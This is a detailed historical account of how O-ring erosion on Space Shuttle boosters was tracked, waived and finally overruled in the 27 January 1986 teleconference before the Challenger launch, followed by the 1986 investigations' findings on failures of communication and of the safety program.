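Payload problems then led NASA to cancel 51-E. Flight 51-D launched instead on 12 April, and its reviews did not revisit what had happened on 51-C. After 51-D returned, both nozzle joints were found to have erosion, up to 0.068 inches deep. The Commission found no mention of this erosion at any later Flight Readiness Review.

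### Cold rubber on a test bench

The damage on 51-C led Thiokol to measure the rubber's resiliency, which the 1982 argument about the backup ring had left out. Its engineers squeezed an O-ring between the flat plates of a testing machine, about as tightly as a joint does. They then drew the plates apart about as far and as fast as the metal moves in a firing motor, and measured how hard the ring pushed against them. At 100 °F the ring stayed in contact throughout. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 °F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

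Thiokol reported the results on 3 June. On 9 August Brian Russell of Thiokol described them in a letter to Marshall, which had asked about the secondary ring in the field joint. He also estimated how long after ignition that ring could still take over from a failed primary:

| Time after ignition | Thiokol's estimate for the secondary ring |
|---|---|
| 0 to 170 milliseconds | It would seal |
| 170 to 330 milliseconds | Reduced probability of sealing |
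| 330 to 600 milliseconds | Only a slight chance of sealing |

Russell added that Thiokol had no reason to suspect the primary ring would fail after the ignition transient, the first fraction of a second, when pressure builds up.

The table shows how the secondary ring's chances of sealing fall as the joint opens, and the bench tests help explain why. The gap is fully open by 600 milliseconds after ignition, but a ring can lose contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, four times as long. At 50 °F, close to the temperature of 51-C, a ring that relied on its own spring would not return to the metal before the booster burned out, about two minutes after ignition.

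But the tests measured only the spring of the rubber. In a motor, the gas also pushes the ring into the gap, so the results did not predict that a joint would leak at 50 or 75 °F. Most earlier Shuttle flights had joints cooler than 75 °F, and their field joints had held. The results mainly raised doubts about the secondary ring, which was the backup, on an ordinary Florida day as well as a cold one. If the primary ring failed late, the secondary might not be touching the metal, and gas could then flow past it without pressing it into place. Cold made this worse by delaying the primary ring's sealing and slowing the secondary ring's recovery.

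The same work also gave engineers a reason to keep flying. The Commission's chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* includes Boisjoly's testimony that bench tests had shown the ring keeping contact during the first 170 milliseconds. He called this his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal circumstances, meaning conditions like those of earlier flights. Thiokol's reported results went no lower than 50 °F. Boisjoly said that he and Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, had been trying to get more resiliency data since October 1985.

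### A primary ring that never sealed

On 25 June 1985, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah took apart the left nozzle joint of flight 51-B, which had flown on 29 April. Another Shuttle mission, 51-G, had already flown before they examined the joint. The primary ring had eroded by up to 0.171 inches, well over half its thickness. The secondary ring had held, but it had eroded by 0.032 inches, the first erosion of a secondary ring on any flight. Mulloy and his colleagues concluded that the primary ring had never sealed. The joint had been at 75 °F, so cold did not explain the failure.

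Thiokol had calculated that a primary ring could lose at most 0.090 inches and later lowered the figure to 0.070. The actual loss was 1.9 times the first figure and 2.4 times the second. It was also more than the 0.125 inches that a ring had lost in tests and still sealed.

The cause of the error mattered more than its size. The calculation covered only rings that sealed, and the 51-B ring had not sealed. Gas continued past it into the space between the two rings, removing rubber for longer, so the calculated limit did not apply. If the ring had sealed and still lost 0.171 inches, engineers could have concluded that the jet was stronger than they thought and raised their estimate. But the analysis did not estimate how often a ring might fail to seal.

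Mulloy made a similar distinction at the Commission's May hearing. He said the model was correct for a primary ring that sealed but did not cover one that failed to seal. He first called it "absolutely correct" for the former case, then withdrew the word "absolutely". His distinction described the mathematics fairly, but Marshall had used the result to clear flights, so the model needed to cover the ways the joint could fail.

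Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, doubted the model even for rings that sealed. He said its makers had drawn an average line through scattered data, with some measurements twice as high as the line and others half as high, so a prediction could easily be half the true value. Mulloy said he had not known this, but that the model had matched Thiokol's own tests well. But tests of rings that sealed could not show how often a ring would fail to seal.

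### The leak check, and Sally Ride's question

Mulloy concluded that the ring in 51-B's nozzle joint had been incapable of sealing from the start, and that the putty had hidden the leak when technicians checked the joint at only 100 psi. The remedy was to check nozzle joints at 200 psi, the pressure already used for field joints.

This plausibly explained one bad ring but gave less assurance about the others. Technicians had checked the field joints on 51-C at 200 psi, and hot gas had still got past two of their primary rings. They had also checked both nozzle joints on 51-G at that pressure, and gas had got past the primary rings there too, though nobody had yet opened those joints when Thiokol found the 51-B damage. The check could show that a ring would hold pressure once seated, but not how quickly it would seat at ignition after the check itself had pushed it the wrong way.

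Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a launch constraint on the field joint as well. He had relied on calculations of maximum erosion for both kinds of joint, she said, and if the nozzle calculation had proved wrong, the field-joint calculation "should be suspect" too. Mulloy answered that the nozzle ring had probably been defective and that the field joints had already passed the stronger leak check.

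Ride had the better argument. In 1984 Marshall had given 0.090 inches as the limit for both joints, assuming that the ring sealed promptly. The leak check made it less likely that a field joint would start with a defective ring, but it didn't show that the limit held for a sound ring that sealed late. The consequences could also be worse in a field joint. On 51-B the secondary ring had stopped the gas, but Thiokol doubted that the secondary ring in a field joint always would.

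Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, asked whether putty that could hold back the leak-check pressure could also hold back the motor pressure that was supposed to seat the primary ring. Mulloy said this had not occurred to him, because the pressure came from the other direction and the putty behaved differently from each side. After the accident, investigators demonstrated the effect Keel described. Nobody appears to have inferred it in 1985, although the leak-check explanation depended on putty blocking pressure.

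### The launch constraint and its waivers

Before the next launch, Marshall and Thiokol extended the model to a joint whose primary ring had failed and calculated that the secondary ring could lose at most 0.075 inches. A ring had survived the loss of 0.125 inches in hot-gas tests, so they considered the joint safe even if 51-B's failure happened again. Arthur Walker, another member of the Commission, observed that Mulloy was now relying on the secondary ring. Mulloy at first denied this, then agreed that he was relying on "the redundancy". Relying on the secondary ring was a reasonable argument for the nozzle joint, but it did not carry over to the field joint.

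On 1 July Thiokol presented the failure to a combined review at Marshall using 34 charts. The next day Mulloy took four charts to Level I and listed the problem as closed, with the higher leak-check pressure as the solution. According to the Commission, nobody mentioned that the erosion far exceeded the 0.070 inches Thiokol had predicted. Headquarters did know about the failure. One of its engineers had been in Utah when Thiokol found the damage, and a memo of 28 June reported it to L. Michael Weeks, who had signed the 1983 waiver. The nozzle damage also prompted Irving Davids to visit Marshall from Headquarters, and the Commission's *Supporting Charts and Documents Referred to During The Commission Investigation and Report* includes a memo he wrote.

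Marshall's problem-tracking system recorded a launch constraint on 10 July, and Mulloy took responsibility for the decision. Under Marshall's 1980 guidelines, an open problem with a critical part constrained launches until engineers had prevented it from recurring, or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next vehicle. Mulloy described a weaker test to the Commission, under which damage could recur on every flight without stopping the next one. He said a constraint meant presenting the latest damage at the readiness review and showing that it was within the "experience base" and that earlier analyses still held.

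Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row: 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, but the Commission found that neither Arnold Aldrich, the Level II program manager, nor Jesse Moore, head of the space flight office at Headquarters, knew of the constraint or the waivers. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known of the constraint either, although Thiokol's letters cited the number of the record that contained it.

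Marshall had also been tracking field-joint erosion since February 1984, in a separate record that listed launch constraints as "none". Read literally, the 1980 guidelines covered this problem too, because the joint was Criticality 1, the problem was open, and Marshall had recorded that more erosion could occur on future flights. Marshall justified flying on the grounds that the rings could survive the damage, but the guidelines called for a reason to think the damage would not happen.

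Once reviewers judged new damage against past damage, the worst earlier damage became the standard for later flights. Nozzle-joint erosion was 0.064 inches deep on flight 51-I in August and 0.075 inches on 61-A in October, and Marshall described both as within experience. On 61-A, soot also passed the primary rings of two field joints, the first field-joint problem since 51-C. The Commission contradicts itself about what Headquarters heard of that flight. In its chapter on the joint, it says that nobody mentioned the O-ring problems at the next Level I review, but in its appendix it quotes a line about the nozzle erosion. It does not report in either place that anyone mentioned the field joints. At the Level I review on 11 December, officials heard that 61-B had produced no anomalies, although rings in both of its nozzle joints had eroded.

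Feynman asked Mulloy why a flight that had narrowly avoided failure should be evidence that the next one would not be worse. Mulloy replied that he had relied on the calculated erosion limit as well as on past flights. That limit applied only if the primary ring sealed.

### Boisjoly's warning

Boisjoly drew a different conclusion from 51-B. On 22 July he wrote that unless Thiokol found a timely solution, NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor or a flight might fail. Nine days later Boisjoly (1985), in *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, told Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, that the company had been wrong to accept that the shuttle could fly without fear of failure while Thiokol studied the joint.

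He said that if a primary ring in a field joint failed to seal as the one on 51-B had, the secondary ring could not keep up with the opening gap and might never come under pressure. Whether the joint held would then be a "jump ball", and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life". He asked Lund to set up a team to solve the problem, with the field joint as its first priority, and warned that otherwise they risked losing a flight and the launch pad.

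The failure Boisjoly described was very close to the one that destroyed Challenger six months later. His memo is the best evidence from the period that someone understood the danger, and it went to an executive with the authority to act. But in the passages the Commission quoted, Boisjoly did not name cold as the trigger or ask Thiokol to stop flying. He thought the outcome was uncertain and wanted a faster repair. Lund could agree that the joint was dangerous and still approve the next motor. On 20 August he announced a task force and wrote that a leak at any joint "would be catastrophic".

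### The August briefing in Washington

NASA Headquarters asked for a briefing on O-ring erosion because of 51-B. On 19 August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall presented all the erosion found so far in the field joints, nozzle joints and igniters. Charts reproduced in *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* include one model for a jet striking the secondary ring and another for blow-by eroding the primary. So by August Thiokol was analysing a ring that failed to seal promptly as a separate case.

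The presenters called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and recommended reducing joint rotation as soon as possible. They warned that if the primary ring leaked, the secondary "may not seal the motor". But they also said it was "safe to continue flying existing design", provided every joint passed a 200 psi leak check, had clean sealing surfaces and squeezed its rings enough.

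The two statements are consistent only if the primary ring in a field joint can be trusted to seal. If it can, a normal flight does not need the backup, and the backup's weakness is a reason to improve the design but not to ground the fleet. After 51-B, the presenters trusted the primary ring because of the leak check. But on 51-C, gas had already got past a ring in a field joint checked at 200 psi. The conditions for safe flight did not address late sealing and included no minimum temperature.

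Headquarters received some of the bench-test results. Boisjoly told the Commission that one of his January 1986 charts came unchanged from the Washington briefing, and that it included the finding that the O-ring could not stay in contact with the metal as the gap opened. As he described it, the chart did not mention temperature. The briefing's conclusions did not mention 51-C's cold launch either. The closest recommendation was for more "hot and cold subscale tests" to improve the erosion models.

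The Commission judged that the erosion history in the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Headquarters officials knew that a primary ring had failed, that the field joint's backup was unreliable and that the engineers wanted a redesign. But the people responsible for the boosters had also told them that it was safe to fly. After the meeting Mulloy asked to close Headquarters' 1984 order for a review of the joints, and flight 51-I launched eight days later.

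### A repair without priority

By the end of August, Thiokol had sent NASA 43 design concepts for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. Its engineers wrote that the field joint posed the greater potential risk because its secondary ring might lose contact with the metal. They also worried about the nozzle joint because its seals were damaged more often and more severely. Thiokol and Marshall still disagreed about how far the field joint opened.

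Some partial remedies were simpler than a new joint. On 22 August Thompson wrote that the seal problem had "lately become acute" and recommended thicker shims and larger O-rings to reduce the risk while engineers worked on a permanent solution. Larger rings were a problem in the joints that Thiokol assembled at its plant. Workers there heated the metal to 325 °F to cure the insulation, and the rubber could expand and overfill its groove. Walker asked why only the field joints could not have larger rings. Thompson said some people had feared that quality inspectors would confuse two nearly identical sizes.

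Senior engineers at Marshall were also dissatisfied. On 5 September James Kingsbury, who directed science and engineering there, told Mulloy that work on the seals did not seem to have the priority he thought it needed. Five days later, Thiokol briefed Marshall on erosion, joint movement and the resiliency of the secondary ring, but left out temperature, even though its own bench tests had shown that resiliency depended on it.

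On 1 October Robert Ebeling, who managed Thiokol's motor ignition system, began a report with the word "HELP!" He wrote that people were delaying the task force "by every possible means". He said that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to it, that the manufacturing, quality and procurement staff it needed were resisting, and that the team was producing more instructional paper than engineering data. Three days later Boisjoly wrote that even NASA could see the team was being blocked, and that NASA was sending an engineer to stay with them from 14 October.

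In December the task force reported one hot-gas test, and the preliminary results indicated that the test chamber needed to be redesigned. Ebeling told the other task force members that Thiokol should not ship any more motors until it had solved the O-ring problem. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

### The request to close the problem

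On 6 December Russell wrote to Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's motor project, asking to close the O-ring erosion problems in the tracking system. He listed 17 reasons, including test results, future tests and the work of the task force. McDonald passed the request to Wear on 10 December and noted that a full solution was still some way off. Closing a problem normally meant that engineers had corrected it and verified the correction. Russell told the Commission that he made the request "because I was asked to do it." He recalled people at Marshall saying in a telephone meeting that Kingsbury wanted problems open for six months or more taken off the list. Kingsbury was not on the call, so this account of his wishes is secondhand, and it seems at odds with his September demand for more urgency.

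Mulloy said he rejected the request because the problem was not resolved. But Marshall's quality staff recorded Thiokol's closure on 18 December, and on 23 January 1986 they marked both the nozzle-joint and field-joint problems as closed. As a result, nobody raised the constraint as an open item at Challenger's readiness reviews. Mulloy and Wear called the entries mistakes. They maintained that the constraint was still in force and that Mulloy had waived it for that flight as well, but the Commission found no record of a waiver.

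The tracking error probably did not change the outcome. Mulloy had waived the constraint six times while it was correctly listed as open. At the May hearing, William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, asked Mulloy whether he would have reacted the same way to Thiokol's objections the night before the launch if the constraint had still been listed as open. Mulloy said he would have.

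## 27 January 1986: how the engineers' objection was overruled

Nobody mentioned the O-rings in the readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for space boosters, certified the motors on 9 January, and the top-level review followed on 15 January. The subject came up only because high crosswinds led NASA to call off the launch at 12:36 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 27 January and reschedule it for 9:38 the next morning, after a night expected to be in the low twenties Fahrenheit.

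### The afternoon calls

Marshall asked about the cold before Thiokol raised it. At about 1 p.m. Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor for Marshall, asked Boyd Brinton of Thiokol whether the company had any concerns about the forecast and what it had said about cold after flight 51-C, which launched in cold weather in January 1985. Brinton telephoned the plant in Utah, and at about 2:30 Robert Ebeling called Roger Boisjoly and other engineers to a meeting. Ebeling told investigators for the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the engineers were "very adamant", because the forecast was far below both the temperatures in their data and those for which they had qualified the motor.

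At about 4 p.m. Ebeling reached Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center. McDonald obtained a forecast of 22 °F at around 6 a.m. the next morning and 26 °F at launch time. He told Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a minimum launch temperature and give their reasons. McDonald wanted this to be an engineering decision, "not a program management decision".

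During the first conference call, which began at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, deputy head of Marshall's Shuttle projects office, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that the right people needed to look into. The Commission's chronology supports Lovingood's interpretation, since it records Thiokol's opinion that the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon.

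Lovingood suggested that William Lucas, Marshall's director, and James Kingsbury, its head of engineering, join the next call. At about 6:30 he telephoned Reinartz again and said that if Thiokol persisted, they should not launch. He also suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Level II. Half an hour later Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, went to see Lucas and Kingsbury at their motel. Reinartz and Mulloy described Thiokol's concern and the planned call, but Reinartz did not recall passing on Lovingood's suggestions. Lucas remembered replying, "fine, keep me informed".

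### The engineers' argument

The main conference began half an hour late, at 8:45 p.m., because Thiokol was still faxing its charts, some of them handwritten. It linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Mulloy told the Commission that, to his knowledge, nobody recorded it, so most of what is known comes from people who described it weeks later, after the accident.

Boisjoly argued that cold would make the primary O-ring take longer to seal after ignition. Cold shrinks the ring slightly, so the metal squeezes it less. It also hardens the rubber, and he compared pushing a hard ring into the gap to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. The grease around the ring also thickens and resists its movement.

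Meanwhile the joint would be opening. Thiokol had estimated that the secondary ring could reliably take over only during the first 170 milliseconds, and was less likely to do so after that. If cold delayed the primary ring beyond that point, hot gas might still be passing it when the secondary ring could no longer seal. A delay of a fraction of a second could therefore be enough to let the joint fail, even if the cold did not ruin the rubber. Boisjoly pointed to the black grease behind the primary rings on 51-C as evidence that cold had already delayed a seal. But nobody could say how long the delay would be at 26 °F.

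Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53 °F or warmer. That was the calculated temperature of the rings on 51-C, the coldest flight so far. Nobody at Thiokol had calculated that joints would leak below 53 °F. Lund later explained the limit by saying, "we just don't know how much further we can go" below the earlier flight. Boisjoly likewise described it as a refusal to fly outside the data they had.

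The 53 °F limit was open to criticism because 51-C, which had flown at that temperature, also had the worst blow-by. If that damage showed danger, the limit allowed the same danger again. Lund answered that the joint had survived 53 °F, because only a little gas had got through and the secondary ring had caught it without serious erosion. Nobody knew how the joint would behave if it were much colder. McDonald thought further analysis might justify a lower limit, but he did not expect anyone to recommend going below 40 °F.

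### Marshall's replies

Someone on the line pointed out that soot had also passed the primary rings on flight 61-A, at 75 °F. McDonald agreed before the Commission that the second-worst blow-by in a field joint had happened at about the highest launch temperature. The objection was strong because the two worst cases had occurred near opposite ends of the temperature range, so cold did not appear to be the cause.

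Boisjoly, who had inspected the hardware himself, replied that the soot on 61-A covered a smaller arc than the soot on 51-C and was less black. 61-A showed that cold was not the only cause of blow-by, but it did not contradict his claim that cold made blow-by worse. Two flights were weak evidence for that claim, and people later argued over whether the charts should have included more flights. McDonald recalled that nobody at Marshall or Thiokol disputed the direction of the effect.

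Other participants cited a ground test in which a motor had fired at an air temperature of 36 °F without erosion or blow-by. Thiokol calculated that the motor's O-rings had been at about 47 °F, so they had sealed below the proposed temperature limit. McDonald testified to the Commission that he had objected to this comparison during the call. The test motor had stood in a heated building until about six hours before firing, and workers had filled the holes in its putty. Even without those differences, the test could not show whether rings 20 degrees colder would seal.

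Thiokol's own charts contained better evidence for launching. In two tests at 30 °F, engineers had pressurized full-thickness rings with cold gas, and the rings had sealed as well as they did at room temperature. Mulloy said that the pressure had risen as fast as in a motor, and inferred that a ring at 30 °F would seal before the joint rotated. The tests did address Boisjoly's point about timing, at close to the temperature expected at launch. But when Sally Ride of the Commission asked about the setup, Mulloy said the ring had not been in an actual joint. The test rig did not reproduce the opening gap, so the tests could not show whether a cold ring would seal in time.

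Participants also asked Boisjoly to quantify the risk. He said he couldn't, and that he knew only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". When they asked for more data, he had none beyond what was on the charts. This was the weakest point in the engineers' case, because they could not say how likely a failure was or at what temperature it would happen, although that did not show that the danger was small.

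Mulloy's case for launching relied on the secondary ring. He said the joint would still have an effective "simplex" seal, meaning one working ring, and that NASA had accepted a single seal when it changed the joint's criticality label in 1982. But that decision assumed that the primary ring would work and the secondary might not, so it did not support Mulloy's argument that the secondary would seal if cold disabled the primary. When Arthur Walker, a physicist on the Commission, asked whether he meant that the second ring would seal if the first failed, Mulloy agreed.

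Marshall's managers also objected to the limit itself. Reinartz said he had understood that Thiokol qualified the motor for 40 to 90 °F, which made a limit of 53 °F look inconsistent. That was a fair criticism of the number, but the forecast of 26 °F was also well below 40 °F. McDonald recalled Mulloy complaining that Thiokol was trying to create new launch commit criteria, the written conditions for stopping a countdown, on the night before a launch. The existing criteria set no limit on joint temperature, and Mulloy emphasized that NASA had flown 24 times under them.

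Newspapers later quoted Mulloy as asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but said he had been describing the consequences of a permanent 53 °F rule. He did not think anyone outside the room at Kennedy had heard them. But McDonald remembered complaints during the main discussion about when they would ever launch. Waiting for warmer weather would have delayed this launch much less. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, said that morning temperatures would probably reach the fifties by Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

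### The request for a caucus

When Mulloy asked for his recommendation, Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. Mulloy restated his own view, and Reinartz then asked George Hardy, now Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, for his opinion. Boisjoly and McDonald recalled Hardy saying that he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Hardy testified that he had said "somewhat appalled" and was referring to Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. He agreed with Mulloy's assessment but said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection.

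Hardy's statement meant that Thiokol could stop the launch by keeping to its position, so it is hard to say that Marshall overruled the company. But Hardy had also made clear that he thought the position was poor, and Thiokol's managers now had to defend it to Marshall, their customer.

Both sides agreed that Kilminster, or someone else at Thiokol, asked for five minutes off the line, but witnesses disagreed about whether Marshall had told Thiokol to reconsider. Mulloy denied it. In his first account to the Commission, on 10 February, McDonald said that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" the data. Two weeks later he could not recall whether NASA had asked or Thiokol had volunteered. Lund remembered Marshall rejecting his reasoning and asking the company to consider other points.

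Just before the break, McDonald asked his colleagues to consider how cold would affect each ring. The leak check left the secondary ring in the right position to seal, while the primary still had to move across its groove. McDonald meant that the primary was at greater risk, but Hardy took the comment as support for launching because it suggested that the backup ring was ready. Mulloy testified that this was the first thing McDonald had said in the conference, which contradicts McDonald's account that he had earlier raised an objection about the ground test. McDonald admitted that he had never said outright that he opposed the launch, although he accepted his company's recommendation against it.

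### The caucus

The break began at about 10:30 p.m. and lasted about half an hour. The line was muted, so nobody at Marshall or Kennedy could hear the discussion in Utah. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president there, began by saying they needed a management decision, according to Boisjoly. Arnold Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again, then stopped when he realized he was not persuading them. Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. He recalled that only he and Thompson kept arguing strongly against the launch, and that no engineer spoke in favor of it.

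According to Mason, the managers reconsidered the evidence and accepted that cold might slow the primary ring and allow some blow-by and erosion. But someone reminded them that in tests a ring with 0.125 inches cut away had still sealed, which he thought had not come across clearly earlier. That was about three times the erosion seen on 51-C, so they concluded that there was plenty of rubber to spare, and that if the primary ring did not seal, the secondary was in position and would seal instead.

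The test with the damaged ring did not address Boisjoly's concern that a ring might seal too late. On flight 51-B, a ring that never sealed had already lost more rubber than the test allowed for.

The conclusion about the secondary ring came closer to addressing Boisjoly's argument. The ring was in position to seal at ignition, and if gas got past the primary early enough, the secondary would probably stop it. But Boisjoly was arguing that cold might delay this sequence until the joint had opened too far for the secondary to seal. To answer that, the managers needed an estimate of the delay. McDonald, waiting in Florida, assumed the caucus was taking so long because the engineers were calculating one. When the call resumed, he heard no estimate, nor any other information he recognized as new.

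Boisjoly testified that after he and Thompson had finished, Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Kilminster later said he thought Mason was asking Lund to settle a disagreement among engineers, which was Lund's job. But Lund had already presented a recommendation based on the engineers' views. The decision now went to four managers: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who ran Thiokol's space division. All four supported the launch.

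Mason and Lund remembered the final discussion as calm and rational, and the decision as a judgment call on uncertain evidence. Boisjoly said nobody had asked for his view of the final chart. He accepted that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide otherwise, but he left the room "feeling badly defeated".

### Who had to prove what

Lund told the Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its motors were ready to fly, but that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The managers tried to prove that the motor would fail but could not. Lund said he recognized the change only several days later.

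Boisjoly also described a conference in which the launch would go ahead unless the engineers could prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe. McDonald told the Commission that at earlier reviews he had to defend even minor manufacturing defects in detail, which he thought was right. He felt under pressure on 27 January because Marshall demanded the same rigor from people who wanted to delay the launch.

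Hardy disagreed, saying that the questions had been penetrating but no different from those at many other reviews, and that anyone could speak. Mason said that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to him, and that lower-level engineers had probably reacted to them more than managers did. It was also reasonable for Marshall to demand an explanation, because NASA had already certified the motor and Thiokol was asking for a new restriction only hours before launch.

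Thiokol had certified the motor before anyone knew how cold it would be at launch, so the certification did not show that the seals would work at 26 °F. Once the forecast changed, someone needed to show that the certification still applied. Marshall and Thiokol's managers instead treated it as valid unless the engineers could prove otherwise. As a result, every gap in the data counted in favor of launching, when it would normally have counted against it.

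Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked Boisjoly whether he had been trying to prove that the seal would fail. Boisjoly said he had. Feynman pointed out that he could not have succeeded, because "five of them didn't". Only one of the six field joints on Challenger's boosters failed. Even excellent data could have shown only that cold made failure more likely, so the engineers faced a standard of proof that they could not have met.

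NASA had a similar exchange the next morning with Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter. Rockwell worried that ice from the launch tower might damage the vehicle, and its representative told NASA that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich's team did not take this as a recommendation against launching. Ice did not cause the accident, and the Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it also thought NASA had appeared to require proof that the launch was unsafe. The burden of proof had therefore changed in NASA's dealings with Rockwell as well as in Mulloy and Hardy's exchange with Thiokol.

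### The reversal and McDonald's objections

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out the company's reasons for launching. He said the cold was still a concern but the data were inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for a signed copy by fax.

The silence misled people outside Utah. McDonald thought the engineers might have reconsidered their data and changed their minds. Hardy had heard them object before the break but did not know they still objected after it. He told the Commission that he would not have recommended launching if he had known. Kilminster had reported the company's decision accurately but had not said that his engineers disagreed with it.

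McDonald refused to sign the recommendation and said it would have to come from the plant. He later rejected press reports that his supervisor had overruled him. Mulloy said that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign and that Kilminster normally signed such documents. Kilminster's signed fax arrived at about 11:45.

While they waited for it, McDonald went on arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He had already challenged them about the motor's qualification during the caucus. Mulloy had replied that the 40 °F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which the forecast put at 55 °F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because so much propellant would stay warm for hours in severe cold while the O-rings froze. When he read the specification later, he acknowledged that it did refer to the propellant. But a temperature range for the propellant gave no assurance about the O-rings.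 McDonald had also suggested waiting until late afternoon, when he expected 48 to 50 °F, but someone told him that NASA had rejected this because of conditions at an overseas emergency landing site.

He now told the NASA managers that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the motor's qualification. He gave three reasons to cancel: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and a storm at sea that was driving the booster recovery ships back toward shore. By his account, the managers replied that these were not his problems, but that they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity.

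### What the launch officials never heard

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich. They told him the recovery ships would be out of position and NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes and nose sections. McDonald, who came in partway through with the fax, recalled that Aldrich asked what the equipment was worth and Mulloy estimated close to a million dollars. They also discussed the ice. Mulloy confirmed that he did not mention the argument with Thiokol, which had ended about 15 minutes earlier. McDonald assumed they had covered the O-rings before he arrived.

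Mulloy said that the O-rings were a Level III matter, which his project had resolved. The launch criteria included weather in the recovery area, so he had to report it, but they did not include joint temperature. He saw no violation and no need for a waiver. Under this reading, he had to tell Aldrich about a possible loss of parachutes but not about a dispute over a seal whose failure could kill the crew. Aldrich, however, said that program requirements called for critical problems to be reported to Level II and then to Level I.

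Reinartz told the Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Level II. *The Challenger Accident* argues that Marshall's managers in general believed the joint was safe, and this was probably true of Reinartz and Mulloy. But Thiokol's engineers were disputing that judgment, and Reinartz did not let Aldrich consider it, despite Lovingood's advice and Thiokol's first recommendation.

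At about 5 a.m. Reinartz and Mulloy told Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern about the weather and that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas saw Kilminster's fax and knew that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended waiting for 53 °F, but he did not tell Aldrich or Jesse Moore, the Level I official responsible for the launch. He said that he was not part of the reporting chain and that Reinartz had presented the issue as settled. He also said he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

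Between 7 and 9 a.m. an inspection team on the pad used an infrared instrument to measure surface temperatures, and found about 25 °F on the left booster and about 8 °F near the bottom of the right one. The 8 °F reading was far below the Commission's later estimate for the failed joint, so it may not have reflected the temperature of the O-rings. The team did not report either figure, because the launch criteria set no limit for surface temperature. At 9 a.m. Aldrich's management team discussed the ice, apparently without mentioning the seals.

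Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy Space Center all told the Commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections before the launch. Thomas said that if he had known about the 53 °F limit, "we wouldn't have launched". That is easier to say in hindsight, but he could have held the countdown without deciding whether Boisjoly or Mulloy was right about the seal, by treating their disagreement as a reason to wait for warmer weather.

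## 1986: what the official investigations blamed

Three official accounts of the accident appeared in 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June, thought the launch would very probably have been stopped if Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the senior officials responsible for it, had heard about the argument with Thiokol. The House Committee on Science and Technology, in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), published on 29 October, doubted that telling them would have changed anything. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman was less concerned with the night of the argument than with why NASA had accepted burned O-rings at all.

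### The Commission: what people failed to pass on

The Commission blamed the decision to launch mainly on a breakdown in communication. It criticized a tendency among Marshall's managers to "contain potentially serious problems" instead of reporting them upward. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice "in order to accommodate a major customer". The Commission inferred this motive, but Jerald Mason, the senior manager in Thiokol's caucus, had said that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him.

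Aldrich told the Commission that he could have learned about the joint in several other ways. Marshall and NASA Headquarters had reviewed the O-rings together in the summer of 1985 without involving his office, which came between them in the reporting chain. Marshall had also dealt directly with Headquarters over money for new motor cases to test the joint in, and a request like that would have alerted him if it had gone through his office. Finally, Marshall did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system his office used to close problems after each flight.

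NASA's safety staff, whose job was to notice such gaps, took no part in the decision. The Rogers Commission wrote in *The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of its report, that it had heard many hours of testimony before realizing that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety or reliability engineer to the conference on 27 January, and none sat on the team that managed the countdown.

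NASA had few such people to invite. Its Chief Engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, Wiley Bunn directed reliability and quality assurance, but he reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware that Bunn's staff were supposed to check. A crew safety panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but it lapsed around the time of the first flight.

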